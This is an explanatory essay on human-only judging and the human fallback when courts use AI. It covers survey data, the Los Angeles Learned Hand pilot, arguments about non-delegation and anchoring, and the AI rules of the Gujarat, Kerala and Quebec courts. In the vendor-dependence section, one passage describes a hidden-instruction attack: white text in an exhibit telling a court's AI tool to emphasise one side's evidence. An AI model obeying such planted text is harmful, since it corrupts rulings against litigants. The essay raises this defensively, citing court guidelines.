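# Human-only court rulings and the human fallback when AI fails

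## What the dispute is about and how courts use AI now

Judges, arbitrators and the lawyers who work for them have begun to use artificial intelligence to find law, summarise evidence and draft decisions. This has started a dispute about what the law should require of people who make binding rulings. Some judges want no AI in the process and have banned it from their chambers. Others welcome it as an aid, provided that a person makes the decision. Some writers doubt that the law should reserve rulings for people at all. There is also a practical worry about courts depending on these tools, since they will still have to decide cases when a tool fails, its vendor withdraws it, or it cannot handle a case.

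### One motion, four arrangements

An ordinary civil motion shows where the positions differ. A 58-year-old woman loses her job and sues her employer for age discrimination. The employer moves for summary judgment, asking the judge to end the case without a trial because, it argues, no reasonable jury could find for her on the evidence. Both sides file briefs and several hundred pages of exhibits, mostly deposition transcripts, which record what witnesses said under oath before trial.

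Suppose first that the court requires an AI-free ruling, in which the judge uses no AI for research, analysis or drafting. The judge reads the transcripts, looks up the case law, decides whether a jury could find discrimination, and writes the order. This requirement is hard to police because the big legal databases now have AI research features built in. *Artificial Intelligence in Federal Courts* (Jaitley, Linna and colleagues, 2026), a survey of American federal judges, quotes one judge who uses no AI tools but whose spouse does and passes on the findings. Another judge asked whether text prediction counted as using AI.

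A judge making an AI-assisted ruling on the same motion might work like Xavier Rodriguez, a federal judge in Texas. He told a Washington Post reporter that in a hypothetical age discrimination case he would start by uploading everything, then ask the tool to pick out statements that appear discriminatory (Wu, *Judges are increasingly using AI to draft rulings and prepare for hearings*). He also has AI build timelines and suggest questions for the lawyers. In areas of law he knows well, he sometimes has it draft the ruling after he has decided. Another judge might ask for the draft before reading the evidence. Both rulings would be AI-assisted and would satisfy a rule that a person must decide, but the draft would have far more chance to shape the second judge's decision.

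In a system where judges step in only on request, software processes the filings and issues the order, which binds both sides unless one of them asks for a judge within, say, thirty days. If the woman's lawyer objects, a judge takes up the motion and may replace the order. This power to reject or replace an AI output in a particular case is called a human override. If she has no lawyer and misses the deadline, no person ever considers her claim. How much the system protects litigants depends largely on what it costs to ask for a judge and whether that judge starts afresh or only looks for errors in the automated order, details that a slogan about "human review" leaves out.

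In the last arrangement, the software's order ends the case and nobody has the power to review or change it. Wu found no court or vendor suggesting that AI take over the judge's role. The *Guidelines on the Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence for Courts* (2025), from the Council of Europe's commission on the efficiency of justice (CEPEJ), would exclude both automated arrangements, because under the guidelines AI output is never binding and everyone keeps effective access to a human judge. The automated versions of summary judgment are therefore hypothetical, and are included here because they show what a requirement of human judgment would forbid.

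### Three demands that people run together

Someone who says that courts need human judges may be asking for any of three things. The first is a human final decision, which means a person must decide the case, whether or not AI helped. The second is that the person decide without AI. The third is a human fallback, which applies to the institution rather than the single case. It means the court must always have people who can decide cases when AI cannot or should not. This requires trained staff, access to the law and case files that does not depend on the AI tool, and enough working hours to handle the caseload.

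A legal system can adopt any of these alone. A court could require a judge's signature on every order but let judges use AI for everything up to the signature. After ten years, few people at the court would have researched a motion from scratch. If the AI went down, the judges would still have the exclusive power to decide, but they couldn't keep up with the docket. That court would have human final decisions but no fallback. Another court could automate routine motions entirely and keep a reserve of judges who regularly decide a sample of cases unaided so that they could take over. The woman in the example would get no human decision from that court, but it could keep working during an outage.

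An AI-free ruling is by definition a person's ruling, so requiring one in a single case also guarantees a human decision. But a system-wide rule that judges must work without AI would not guarantee that a person decides every case. A legislature could send small debt claims to an automated process and forbid AI to the judges who hear everything else. Thousands of debtors would then never reach a person, and there would be too few judges to take on the debt claims if the software failed.

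The CEPEJ guidelines combine demands for human rulings and human fallback. They insist that a human make the final decision, but they permit AI assistance, up to proposed drafts in highly standardised procedures, and give judges a right to opt out of AI suggestions. They cover fallback in less detail, stating that before the most advanced uses, courts should have clearly defined protocols for rolling the technology back. Such a protocol helps only if staff can still do the work without the software.

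### Who counts as an adjudicator

Many binding rulings come from people who are not called judges, though much of the debate is about judges. Here, an adjudicator is anyone who makes a binding ruling. Hearing officers and tribunal members decide whether a person keeps a benefit or a licence. Arbitrators are private individuals, often practising or retired lawyers, whom the parties choose and pay. Courts enforce their awards with only narrow review. California's constitution also lets a member of the state bar try a case as a temporary judge if the parties agree. The Los Angeles court was recruiting temporary judges in March 2021, with a compulsory remote training session, according to a notice on the San Fernando Valley Bar Association's *New Judgment Assistance Pilot Program* page.

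The breadth of the category affects how any rule should be drafted. A ban that covers only permanent judges would not apply to a lawyer who sits as a temporary judge, even though she may use AI in her work for clients. An arbitrator's powers come from the parties' agreement, so the parties could decide for themselves in each case whether to allow AI, which litigants in a public court cannot do. Law clerks and research attorneys fall outside the definition because they do not rule, but they do much of the reading. A rule that bound only the person who signs the ruling would leave them free to use any AI tool.

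### The technology and its failures

Generative AI systems produce new text or other content on request. The ones that courts use are large language models, which learn patterns from vast amounts of text and generate a plausible continuation of whatever the user supplies. This makes them good at summaries and first drafts, but it also explains their best-known fault, hallucination, which is output that is plausible but false. CEPEJ separates hallucinations that contradict the source text from those that add false material to it, and either kind can affect a court. One judge in the survey by Jaitley and colleagues described a law clerk who finished a memo and then, out of curiosity, asked an AI tool to write its own version. Of the 11 cases in the AI version, 10 did not exist. Another judge had heard from a colleague about an AI-generated transcript summary that included a witness who never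 testified.

Tools that draw on a legal database can reduce the number of fake cases. Jaitley and colleagues point out that subtler errors, such as a wrong summary of what a real case held, are harder to eliminate. Many mistakes of both kinds have reached courts. CalMatters' *California judges are testing a new AI clerk* (2026) cites researcher Damien Charlotin, who has documented nearly 90 instances of AI-related mistakes in California courts alone since August 2024. Most came from lawyers and self-represented litigants, though two federal judges have also issued rulings with invented citations.

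Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. CEPEJ calls one version of it the "bubble effect", in which a judge, impressed by the system's apparent efficiency and accuracy, stops consulting the original databases and the underlying documents. Deskilling happens more slowly, as people lose a skill because they rely on a tool for it. Each can make the other worse, since a judge who no longer does research unaided is less able to notice when the machine's research is wrong.

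Risk scores are an older technology than generative AI and work differently. A risk score is a statistical estimate of how likely a defendant is to reoffend or miss a court date, based on facts such as age and criminal record. The judge receives a number or category without written reasons. The best-known system is COMPAS, from the United States. An analysis cited by CalMatters found that COMPAS was more likely to label Black people as at risk of committing further crimes than white people with a similar record. People often use evidence about risk scores in arguments about generative AI, but it only partly applies, because a score is one input to a decision, while a drafted ruling contains a conclusion and the argument for it.

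### How many judges use AI

The best figures for the United States come from Northwestern University. The researchers listed 1,738 active federal judges, drew a random sample of 502 with the same proportion from each of four types of judge, and emailed them a five-minute questionnaire in December 2025. Of those sampled, 112 (22.3%) replied. Bankruptcy judges had the highest response rate (31 of 92), followed by district judges (43 of 182) and magistrate judges (32 of 177). Only six of 51 appeals judges replied, so the survey provides almost no information about appeals courts.

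| How often the judge uses any listed AI tool for work | Share of 112 judges |
|---|---|
| Daily or weekly | 22.4% |
| Monthly | 19.6% |
| Rarely | 19.6% |
| Never | 38.4% |

The university announced the study under the title *Federal judges report broad adoption of AI tools* (2026). The title fits the 61.6% of responding judges who had used at least one tool, but it overstates regular use. Judges used AI mostly for preparatory tasks. Of the 110 who answered the question on tasks, 30.0% used it for legal research and 15.5% for reviewing documents. Only two judges (1.8%) used it to draft documents filed in cases, such as orders and opinions, and 4.5% used it to inform decisions. Two judges ticked a box for using AI to "make decisions", but the questionnaire did not define the phrase. Staff seem to use AI slightly more than judges do, most often for legal research (39.8%), but several judges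 admitted that they did not know what their clerks were doing.

Jaitley and colleagues calculate a margin of error of 9 percentage points, which covers random sampling error but not any bias from the 390 judges who didn't respond. Those judges may have ignored the survey because AI doesn't interest them, or because they use it and would rather not say so. If none of them had used AI, the true share of users in the sample would be about 14%; if all had, it would be about 91%. Neither extreme is likely, but the survey's estimate depends heavily on the assumption that the judges who didn't respond resemble those who did. Fifteen judges reported using a listed tool, three of them weekly, but also ticked "I don't use AI in my work". Counting them as non-users would lower the share of users to about half. Rodriguez, the Texas judge, is a co-author of the paper and an enthusiastic user of AI, though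 only the Northwestern researchers handled the raw responses.

The same survey recorded the rules judges set for their own chambers. A third of the judges permit AI, and some of those encourage it. Another 20.4% formally prohibit it, 17.6% discourage it without a formal ban, and 24.1% have no official policy. In the federal courts, whether chambers may use AI on a case therefore already depends on which judge is assigned to it.

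European evidence is less detailed. In October 2025 CEPEJ surveyed the members of its European Cyberjustice Network and reported replies from 33 of the 43 member states it had approached. Of the respondents, 46% confirmed that their courts used generative AI. Among those, 74% named standard products such as Microsoft Copilot or ChatGPT and 52% named customised ones, with some naming both. Summarising documents and other editorial help were the most common uses, and no respondent mentioned using generative AI to estimate legal outcomes numerically. The respondents were not a sample of judges, and a country with one small pilot counts the same as a country where every judge has a licence. The 46% may also be based on something other than one answer per state, since 15 answers out of 33 make 45% and 16 make 48%. The survey supports little more than the claim that courts in a good number of European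 states use generative AI somewhere.

The United Kingdom's senior judiciary has published a position statement on its own use of AI. According to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New Position Statement On Judicial Use Of AI* (2026), the judges describe pilots ranging from document summaries to transcription, and hold that AI should support judicial decisions without replacing them.

### The Los Angeles pilot

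The survey figures suggest that few judges use AI on the text of their rulings, but the Superior Court of Los Angeles County is trying it. It is the largest trial court in the United States, with nearly 600 judicial officers and about 1.2 million new cases a year. In February 2026 it began testing Learned Hand, a drafting tool from a start-up of the same name, which was also the name of a celebrated American federal judge. The tool combines language models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Six civil judges and their research attorneys have access under a contract worth roughly $314,000, and the pilot runs into early 2027.

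The age discrimination motion would move through the system in roughly these stages. A judge or research attorney uploads the briefs and exhibits. *Learned Hand AI*, Legaltech Hub's directory entry for the product, says the software can also take files directly from a court's case management system. The software extracts the relevant facts from the record and arranges them to suit the type of motion, because summary judgment calls for different preparation than, for example, a dispute over the disclosure of documents. It then does legal research and analysis. Learned Hand's announcement of the partnership lists drafting and citation checks as the last stages, with each output linked to the case file.

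The draft may be a tentative ruling, a provisional decision that California judges commonly issue before a hearing so that lawyers know what they have to argue against. According to the Los Angeles Times' *AI pilot program in L.A. County courts will help judges craft rulings*, the tool can imitate a judge's style using samples of the judge's writing. A process called "Deep Verify" then compares every sentence with the sources. The court requires the judge to review and edit the draft before adopting it.

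On paper, then, the pilot leaves the final decision to a human, but its critics worry that judges will see a draft before they have formed a view. Nathan Hochman, the county's district attorney, told the Los Angeles Times that such a draft greatly influences the judge's view, and he said the same of drafts by human clerks. A judge outside the pilot said anonymously that even a rejected draft becomes the reference point. Samantha Jessner, a judge who is testing the tool, described a safer sequence to Wu. She uses the tool to find the controlling authorities and to help with drafting, but does not rely on it to decide how to rule. It is not publicly known whether all six judges work in that order.

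It is unclear whether the tool has been used in live cases. The court's executive officer, David Slayton, told CalMatters that the judges mainly use it to conduct research, summarise motions and help draft tentative rulings. A court spokesperson told the same outlet that it is being tested on motions the court has already decided, and that implementation is months if not years away. Both statements can be true only if the judges are drafting tentative rulings on those motions, which is hard to reconcile with the rule about review before adoption. The contract allows testing on live cases. Litigants cannot find out, because the court's policy requires disclosure only when generative AI wrote an entire document, and the court would not say whether the parties know about the tests.

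The contract also permits the tool for criminal motions to suppress evidence and for motions for relief after conviction, but Slayton says the court will not extend the tool beyond civil cases until it has evaluated it. The superior court of Riverside County, also in Southern California, has a smaller trial under a $10,000 agreement. Seven attorneys have access, chiefly for research memos, and the court's chief executive says that nobody there uses the tool for tentative rulings. The Michigan Supreme Court has gone beyond civil cases, using Learned Hand since the summer of 2025 in reviewing applications for permission to appeal, including criminal ones.

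Results would settle some of this dispute, but neither the Los Angeles court nor the company appears to have released findings from the pilot by early October. The court evaluates the tool every quarter against what it expects of law clerks and research attorneys, such as accurate research and sound analysis, but it has not explained how it measures them. Shlomo Klapper, the company's founder, argues that a machine has an advantage over a human because people can test it for bias. When CalMatters reported this in May 2026, the company had not published results from its own tests for bias or accuracy. Law360's *Legal AI Co. Clio Acquires Judiciary-Focused Learned Hand* reports that Clio, a large legal technology company, has announced its acquisition of the start-up.

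## The case for rulings made without AI

The stronger arguments against AI in judges' chambers would apply even to a tool that never made a mistake, unlike the complaint about invented citations, which better software would resolve. Some of these arguments, though, support only a requirement that a person make the decision, not that the ruling be made without AI, even when their proponents want much more.

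### A duty that judges cannot delegate

The law gives the power to judge to specific people, appointed through a set process. A judge who falls ill cannot send her brother to hear her cases, even if he is an excellent lawyer, because she cannot delegate that power. The case for delegating it to software is even weaker, because software cannot take an oath and nobody can discipline it or remove it from office.

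The Cour supérieure du Québec's *Lignes directrices sur l’utilisation de l’intelligence artificielle générative par les juges*, which the province's other main courts also adopted in August 2026, forbids judges to delegate any part of their decision-making to generative AI. The four chief justices who signed the guidelines reason that such a system has neither judgment nor conscience and is accountable to nobody. The Council of Bars and Law Societies of Europe (CCBE) took the same position in a 2021 paper, quoted in Farooqui's *A Procedural Right to a Human Judge* (2026), which opposed letting judges delegate "all or part" of their decision-making power to an AI tool. Under the *Guidelines on the Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Judicial Activities* of Quebec's labour tribunal, the Tribunal administratif du travail, the administrative judge who examined a case is the one who decides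 it.

In April 2026 Martin Sheehan, a judge of the Quebec Superior Court, annulled an arbitration award in a dispute between an association of residential care providers and Santé Québec, the provincial health agency. The award relied on legal authorities that did not exist and that AI had probably generated. According to *AI's use in legal decisions poses major risks*, an opinion piece in the student newspaper The Tribune, Sheehan held that the arbitrator could not delegate his authority to a third party, much less to a language model. The principle suits arbitration well, because the parties agree to be bound by the person they appoint. But the case is a poor test of the principle, because an award based on invented authorities would be open to challenge even if a person had invented them. It would be harder to rule on an arbitrator who used accurate AI research and agreed with all of it.

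The best reply is that law clerks research motions and draft opinions, and few lawyers think a judge who adopts a clerk's draft has unlawfully given her power away. Defenders of the duty can answer that the judge can ask a clerk why he left out a case, and can dismiss him if he is careless. That shows she supervises him, but he still does part of the work. If she can adopt his draft and still be the one who decided, the same should be true of a machine's draft, provided she has really considered it. The argument therefore supports requiring a human to make the final decision, but it supports an AI-free ruling only if research and drafting are themselves part of deciding.

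### Writing the reasons

Many judges believe that drafting is part of deciding. American judges sometimes say that an opinion "won't write", meaning they settled on an outcome and then found they couldn't justify it on paper.

Suppose the judge in the age discrimination case has read the exhibits and intends to grant the employer's motion. A manager said he wanted "fresh energy" on the team, but he testified that the employee's sales were poor. When she tries to explain why no reasonable jury could find discrimination, she notices that her explanation works only if the jury believes the manager. Deciding whom to believe is the jury's job, so she has to deny the motion. If she had started from a fluent draft in the employer's favour, she might have checked the citations, found them correct and signed.

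The argument assumes that a conclusion is provisional until the judge has written out the reasons, which is hard to dispute. It also assumes that writing reasons tests a conclusion better than reading somebody else's. This is more doubtful, because a careful editor also finds gaps, and a judge could ask the tool for the best opinion on the other side, which few judges have time to write themselves. Judges sometimes rule orally from the bench, and juries usually give no reasons at all. Legal systems accept these decisions as valid, so writing cannot be essential to every decision. Writing is more plausibly a check that matters most in close cases. Its value depends on how often judges change their minds while writing, which is hard to measure because abandoned drafts rarely survive.

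Even if fully accepted, this argument applies only to letting AI write the reasons, not to using it to search for precedents or prepare a timeline. The Quebec courts draw roughly the same line. They advise judges not to use AI to write any part of the analysis or the orders, but a judge may start from AI-generated text for purely descriptive passages if she verifies and reworks it. This distinction assumes that the description comes before the reasoning and does not affect it. But in a summary judgment order, whether the "fresh energy" remark appears in the statement of facts may decide the motion.

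### The machine's first draft

Another argument is that a judge who reads a draft ruling before forming her own view may end up closer to the draft than she would have been without it. Psychologists call this anchoring, the tendency to stay too close to the first figure or suggestion one sees. The Quebec guidelines include anchoring among the risks that judges should be able to recognise.

The worry overlaps with automation bias, but it applies even to a judge who verifies every sentence of a draft and finds no errors. She could still reach a different result than she would have reached alone, because close motions often have two defensible outcomes and the draft supports one of them. A feature such as Learned Hand's Deep Verify, which compares each sentence with the sources, can't detect this influence when every sentence is accurate.

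Judges already read the parties' briefs, and often a clerk's memo, before deciding a case, but the briefs argue opposite sides. A clerk's memo may well steer the judge, as the Los Angeles district attorney concedes, but one clerk's leanings affect only one chambers. If every judge in a court used the same AI tool, it could push all of them the same way, and if the appeal court used it too, an appeal might not correct the error.

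A better reply is to have judges do their own analysis first. The Quebec guidelines come with an optional checklist that includes a step on anchoring. The judge asks whether she formed her own analysis before consulting the tool, kept its text from becoming the starting point for her reasons, and kept a record of her earlier thinking. If not, she should refrain from using the tool. Samantha Jessner, the Los Angeles judge, gives similar priority to her own judgment by not relying on her AI tool to decide how to rule.

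Such a rule answers the argument without banning AI, but it has two weaknesses. Nobody can enforce it without looking into a judge's private notes. It also gives up much of the time that AI was supposed to save, because the judge has to read the file herself first. She can't rely on an AI summary instead, because a summary can steer her just as a draft can. If a summary of the depositions omits the "fresh energy" remark, it has shaped her view before any draft exists. The argument therefore supports a rule stricter than requiring a human final decision but looser than requiring an AI-free ruling. The judge would not use AI to read or draft anything in the case until she had formed a view, and could use it freely after that.

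### Dependence on a vendor

Judges are supposed to be independent of the government, the parties and, when deciding a case, other judges. People who worry about vendors want judges to be independent of software suppliers too. The company behind a tool chooses the model, writes its standing instructions and decides when to update it, and these choices could affect rulings even if the company does not intend to influence any case. If an update made the model slightly more likely to conclude that no reasonable jury could side with an employee, outcomes would shift across the whole court. No judge would have chosen the shift, and judges might not notice it.

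The Quebec courts consider the opacity of these systems reason enough for caution. Farooqui, drawing on an essay by the legal scholar Marcin Górski, objects that an AI system cannot be independent as a judge is, because the people who program or train it still control it. That control can also pass to another company. Clio, which sells software to law firms, has announced its acquisition of Learned Hand, and some of its customers may appear before courts that use the tool. Litigants could also influence a system, and the Quebec guidelines warn that documents from the parties may contain hidden instructions to AI tools. For example, an employer's exhibit could include a line in white text telling any such tool to emphasise the employee's poor sales.

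Courts have relied on commercial legal databases for decades, and the companies that run them decide which cases appear at the top of a search. Relying on an AI model is a similar but much greater dependence, because a model can argue for an outcome and a list of cases doesn't. Courts could reduce this dependence by running a model on their own servers, fixing the version and testing each update before judges see it. The Quebec courts see potential in specialised tools that courts have evaluated and authorised, but say that none is available to them yet.

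Public control brings its own danger. According to Farooqui, China's Supreme People's Court uses AI partly to monitor and guide lower judges and to prevent deviations it hasn't approved. Judges in that position may be free of commercial vendors, but their superiors have more control over them.

The argument best supports rules about who controls the tool and limits on how far a court relies on it. Rulings made without AI would remove the problem, but so would less drastic measures. Requiring a human to make the final decision would not solve it, because a judge can sign every order personally and still be unable to work without the vendor. The argument better supports a human fallback, since a court that can work without the software can reject the vendor's terms.

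### Judgment by someone who could be judged

The last argument is that people should be judged by someone who could be judged in turn, an idea the legal scholars Kiel Brennan-Marquez and Stephen Henderson call role-reversible judgment. A judge who sends a man to prison is bound by the same law and could be tried for a crime herself, so his sentence comes from someone with the same standing in the community. An AI system cannot go to prison, lose a job or owe damages, so its ruling would lack this quality however accurate it was.

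This argument's appeal is partly psychological, since people may take more care with a rule that could be used against them. If care were the only concern, a sufficiently careful machine would do just as well. The more durable claim is that equals owe each other judgment by an equal, which no accuracy test could support or refute.

The argument from role reversal is weaker in real courts because the judge and the person judged often can't change places. A citizen who decides immigration cases will not face deportation. A federal judge with life tenure cannot lose her job as the woman in the example did. Defenders can reply that the judge is still subject to the law in general, if not to the particular rule. This is true, but it is less impressive than the claim that the two could change places. Juries perhaps fit that claim better, and Farooqui makes the related point that an AI could not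 meaningfully be a defendant's "peer", but juries decide only some cases.

However strong the argument is, it supports only having a human make the final decision. A judge who used AI to find the case law could stand in the litigant's position just as well as one who used a printed digest. The argument would exclude a ruling that is a judge's in name only, as when a judge signs forty machine drafts in an afternoon without thinking about them.

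### Whether fair-trial guarantees already require a human judge

Some lawyers believe that international law already contains a right to a human judge. Article 6 of the European Convention on Human Rights guarantees a fair and public hearing by an independent and impartial tribunal established by law. Article 14 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, a United Nations treaty, uses very similar words. Neither article expressly requires the tribunal to be human, but Farooqui argues that both imply this and that lawmakers should now make it explicit.

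He first argues from history. Non-human judges were science fiction when governments drafted the European Convention in 1950, so he thinks the drafters took the requirement of a human judge for granted. They probably did, but that doesn't show that the Convention requires one. The drafters must also have assumed that courts would keep their files on paper, and nobody thinks Article 6 forbids electronic ones. The argument needs a reason why a human judge, unlike a paper file, is part of what makes a trial fair.

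Farooqui looks for that reason in the duties of courts. Under the case law of the European Court of Human Rights, a court must genuinely hear and consider the parties' arguments. He doubts that an algorithmic judge could do this, since it could not explain its reasoning in accessible language or be cross-examined. Neither example is convincing, because language models now write long, readable reasons, although these may not reflect what produced the output, and litigants can't cross-examine human judges either. More generally, an argument based on what machines cannot do weakens as they improve, so it can support only a provisional right.

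Górski's argument is less vulnerable to this problem. According to Farooqui, he holds that an algorithmic court would always lack the conscience and personal autonomy that an independent tribunal needs. But Górski concludes more cautiously that, under present conditions, replacing judges with AI "does not seem to be reconcilable" with a fair trial.

The reading of Article 6 that depends least on the state of the technology rests on human dignity. In *AI in the Courtroom*, Lefley treats dignity as a principle for interpreting the article and takes it to include protection from dehumanisation. A person judged by a machine may not be heard, and receives no human judgment or empathy. Lefley concludes that this "thicker" reading strongly suggests keeping human judges at the core of the process. Farooqui reports that Zou and Lefley (2025) go further in a related chapter and find that Article 6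 includes a right to a human judge. The argument is weaker because dignity has had little attention in this context, as Lefley acknowledges, and because the European Court would have to adopt the thicker reading.

Farooqui accepts that no European court has yet had to consider an AI judge, but his position has institutional support. Margaret Satterthwaite, the UN Special Rapporteur on the independence of judges and lawyers, has told the General Assembly that the right to an independent and impartial tribunal "requires access to a human judge". A recital to the European Union's AI Act states that final judicial decisions must remain human. However, a rapporteur's report does not bind states, and a recital explains a law but does not create duties by itself. Farooqui overstates the Act when he says it prohibits fully automated adjudication. By his own description, the Act classifies AI that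 helps courts apply the law as high-risk and allows it if it meets strict requirements.

He also finds an implied right in American due process, but his leading case supports AI assistance at least as well. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed a judge to consider a COMPAS risk score at sentencing, as long as the score was not the sole basis for the sentence and the defendant could respond to it.

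A European court would probably find some right to a human judge if a government replaced judges with software. But even the right's supporters do not claim that it entitles anyone to a ruling made without AI. Farooqui's version requires that human judicial officers make or "superintend" final determinations. Superintending sounds weaker than deciding, and a judge who approves automated rulings in batches might satisfy that requirement. Farooqui describes a lending case in Hangzhou, China, in which an AI system analysed the evidence and recommended an outcome. The judge reportedly finished the case in 30 minutes and issued the judgment in their own name. Farooqui recognises that judges can end up approving such recommendations without scrutiny, and cites the researcher Binns for the view that the human must be able to question and override the system.

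The CCBE went further, calling for the entire decision-making process to remain "human-driven" and for a right to a human judge at all stages. Those demands could apply to AI drafting. Lefley's point about being heard might also require more than a human signature. If a judge has read only a machine's summary of a woman's testimony, the judge may not have heard her. A litigant could try that argument under Article 6, but it would only support requiring the judge to read the testimony, and the judge could still use AI for other work.

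### The strictest court rules

Some courts have turned these arguments into rules. The High Court of Kerala issued India's first court policy on AI in July 2025. The High Court of Gujarat followed in April 2026 with a longer one, which TaxGuru has reproduced in full. Quebec's joint guidelines came in August. The table shows what each provides. The Kerala entries are based on the ten guidelines in Bar and Bench's *In a first, Kerala High Court issues policy for use of AI*.

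| | Gujarat | Kerala | Quebec |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status | Binding; a breach is misconduct | Binding on the district judiciary | Recommendations |
| Research | Permits finding precedents, extracting what a case decided and help with interpreting statutes; users must verify results | Permits approved tools, including case-law databases with AI features; judges must verify every citation | Permits locating information in a specific document; does not extend to open web research |
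| Analysis | Forbids AI, even indirectly, for interpreting facts, weighing arguments or applying law; forbids sorting evidence and summarising testimony | Forbids using AI to arrive at findings or reliefs | Advises against AI for legal reasoning, evidence and credibility; permits strictly descriptive summaries, and timelines of facts the judge has identified |
| Drafting | Forbids composing a judgment with AI, even if a judge reviews it; permits an outline that the judge rewrites | Forbids using AI to arrive at an order or judgment; no separate rule on wording | Advises against AI for the analysis, justification or orders; permits AI text as a basis for descriptive passages |
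| Editing | Permits improving the language and structure of draft judgments and correcting typing errors | No express rule | Advises against it for draft judgments; permits it for the judge's other texts |

Gujarat and Quebec disagree about which tasks are safe to give to AI. In the age discrimination case, a Gujarat judge could use an approved tool to find precedents and later to polish her order, but not to summarise a deposition. A Quebec judge could in principle get a descriptive summary of the deposition, but the guidelines would discourage her from using AI for open-ended research or putting her draft order into the tool at all. Both courts start from the belief that judging is inherently human, but that belief doesn't settle which tasks AI may do, so they have had to decide separately which tasks are part of judging.

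Quebec's guidelines allow AI to help report what a witness said, and in what order, in a form that the judge can check against the source. Only the judge may decide what is relevant, decisive or credible. This distinction is sensible for a transcript but hard to apply to a summary, because whoever shortens two hundred pages to two has to decide what matters. The confidentiality rules also leave little room for the permitted uses, since judges should not give a tool confidential or identifiable data, notes on a pending case or draft judgments. According to the checklist, very little material connected with deliberation falls outside these categories in practice.

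### What Gujarat's policy allows

The Indian press described the Gujarat policy differently. Bar and Bench's *Gujarat High Court bans use of AI by judges, court staff* described it as a ban on using AI to draft orders and prepare judgments. Prasad (2026), in *Gujarat High Court Bars Judges From Using Artificial Intelligence In Decision Making*, reported the same ban but listed drafting and research assistance among the permitted uses. Scroll, citing Bar and Bench, reported that the ban applies even if a judge reviews the output, but that the policy allows limited research.

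The confusion comes from the policy itself. Clause 7 permits AI for legal research and for "any preparatory intellectual work supporting adjudication", and lets judges use it to outline judgments and improve their language. Clause 8, which opens "notwithstanding any other provision", absolutely prohibits using AI to draft orders and prepare judgments, and also prohibits using it, directly or indirectly, for any aspect of applying the law. Lawyers normally give priority to a clause with that opening. Read literally, clause 8 would cancel most of clause 7, since searching for precedents is at least indirectly part of applying the law.

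The two clauses are better read so that both have some effect. AI may find authorities and tidy the judge's prose, but the judge has to supply the findings and the reasoning. The High Court is unlikely to have listed the permitted uses in such detail only to ban them on the next page. This reading also fits the policy's guiding principles, which exclude AI from "substantive" order drafting, and a separate item in clause 8, which forbids AI to author or "substantially compose" a judgment, even if a judge later reviews it. The words about review apply to composing judgments and binding rulings, so Scroll's report is wrong to apply them to the whole ban. LiveLaw's *Artificial Intelligence In Decision Making 'Risky'* (2026) reports that Sunita Agarwal, Gujarat's chief justice, has also said that the aim is not to prohibit AI.

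Using AI to outline a judgment is harder to justify, because planning a judgment's structure looks very much like preparing one. A cautious judge would avoid it, since a breach counts as misconduct. The policy also bars judges from entering details of pending cases or unreported orders into public AI tools, so polishing a draft with AI requires a private tool that the High Court has approved. The policy covers AI features in word processors and email too, which would answer the American judge who wondered whether text prediction counts.

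### Whether any of them requires an AI-free ruling

None of the three does. Gujarat permits AI research, which is enough to take a ruling outside the definition.

Kerala's rules are less clear, because a judge who reaches a decision unaided and then has an approved tool write it up has arguably not used AI to "arrive at" it. BOOM's *AI Can Assist, Not Decide* describes a stricter policy, under which judges may not draft orders with generative AI and may use approved tools only for non-judicial work. But the guidelines that Bar and Bench lists require judges to verify citations from approved tools, including AI-assisted case-law databases, and that duty would make little sense if the tools could play no part in judicial work. SpicyIP's *Bench and Bot* (2025) points out that the policy binds the district courts but does not address the High Court. A principle that judging is a human duty would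 apply to senior judges too, so the policy looks more like supervision of lower courts than an application of that principle.

Quebec's chief justices use the strongest language. In the press release announcing the guidelines, Cour supérieure du Québec's *Utilisation de l’intelligence artificielle générative par les juges* (2026), they say that generative AI cannot carry out the act of judging "même en partie" (even in part). However, the same release calls the guidelines recommendations. CFJC Today's *Quebec courts say generative AI cannot replace judges’ reasoning* (2026) reported that judges may use AI to correct or rephrase their own text but should not give it draft judgments, although these are probably what judges would most want to correct. The article links the courts' urgency to a La Presse report in March about a decision that cited non-existent cases, which raised suspicions that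 a judge had used AI.

The Quebec Superior Court had recently been more willing to try AI. *Quebec Superior Court launches AI pilot project* (Millán, 2025) described a trial in which some 20 judges could use AI for research, translation and draft judgments, but not for deciding cases. The court set up the trial partly because several judges were already using such tools on their own, without oversight, according to its summary of the results, *Artificial Intelligence Pilot Project* (Superior Court of Québec, 2026). The joint guidelines came four months after that summary. They are meant for courts that have no secure, authorised tool, and the judges who adopted them expect to revise them as such tools appear. Part of Quebec's caution therefore concerns the security of current tools and could disappear with a more secure one.

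Other courts come closer to an AI-free rule in far fewer words. About a fifth of the American federal judges in the Northwestern survey formally prohibit AI in their chambers. The Newfoundland and Labrador Court of Appeal said in a Canadian Lawyer survey that it does not sanction the use of generative AI by judges or law clerks, although it has no specific rules on it. That position covers only generative AI, so it would not by itself rule out a legal database that ranks search results with an older kind of machine learning.

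## The case for AI assistance with a human final decision

Many courts have adopted a looser rule than those in Gujarat and Quebec. AI may search, summarise and even draft, provided that a person decides the case and is responsible for the result. The Victorian Law Reform Commission's *Appendix C*, a survey of court policies, lists many versions of this rule. Brazil's National Council of Justice lets judges use AI to support their work but leaves them responsible for the final decision. Under Delaware's interim policy, judges and staff "may not delegate their decision-making function". Supporters of this position usually agree that judges must not give away the power to decide, but they deny that working from a machine's draft does so.

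### Why supporters accept machine drafts

American judges have worked from other people's drafts for generations. A law clerk reads the briefs and writes a memo recommending an outcome, and if the judge agrees, much of the memo may end up in the ruling. The Daily Journal's *The horror isn't AI, it's what we're doing without it* replies to a retired appeals judge who tested an AI tool and found its competence alarming. It argues that each of his objections "applies with the same force to law clerks and staff attorneys", and that no one has ever called their drafting an abdication of judicial authority. The second claim may be too strong, since the Los Angeles district attorney worries about the influence of clerks' drafts too, but courts still use them.

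The blog post *Why AI isn't like a law clerk* offers a reason why readers tolerate clerks drafting opinions. On an appeals court, an opinion signed by one judge sets out a position that the other judges on the panel can accept. It matters because of the court's authority, so nobody minds much who wrote it, even if a clerk drafted every sentence. Despite the post's title, this reasoning supports AI assistance, because if authorship hardly matters when a clerk writes, it is difficult to see why it should matter when software does. The explanation works less well for a trial judge who sits alone, as in the age discrimination case. There the worry about drafting was that the judge might never test her conclusion, which a collective institution can't do for her.

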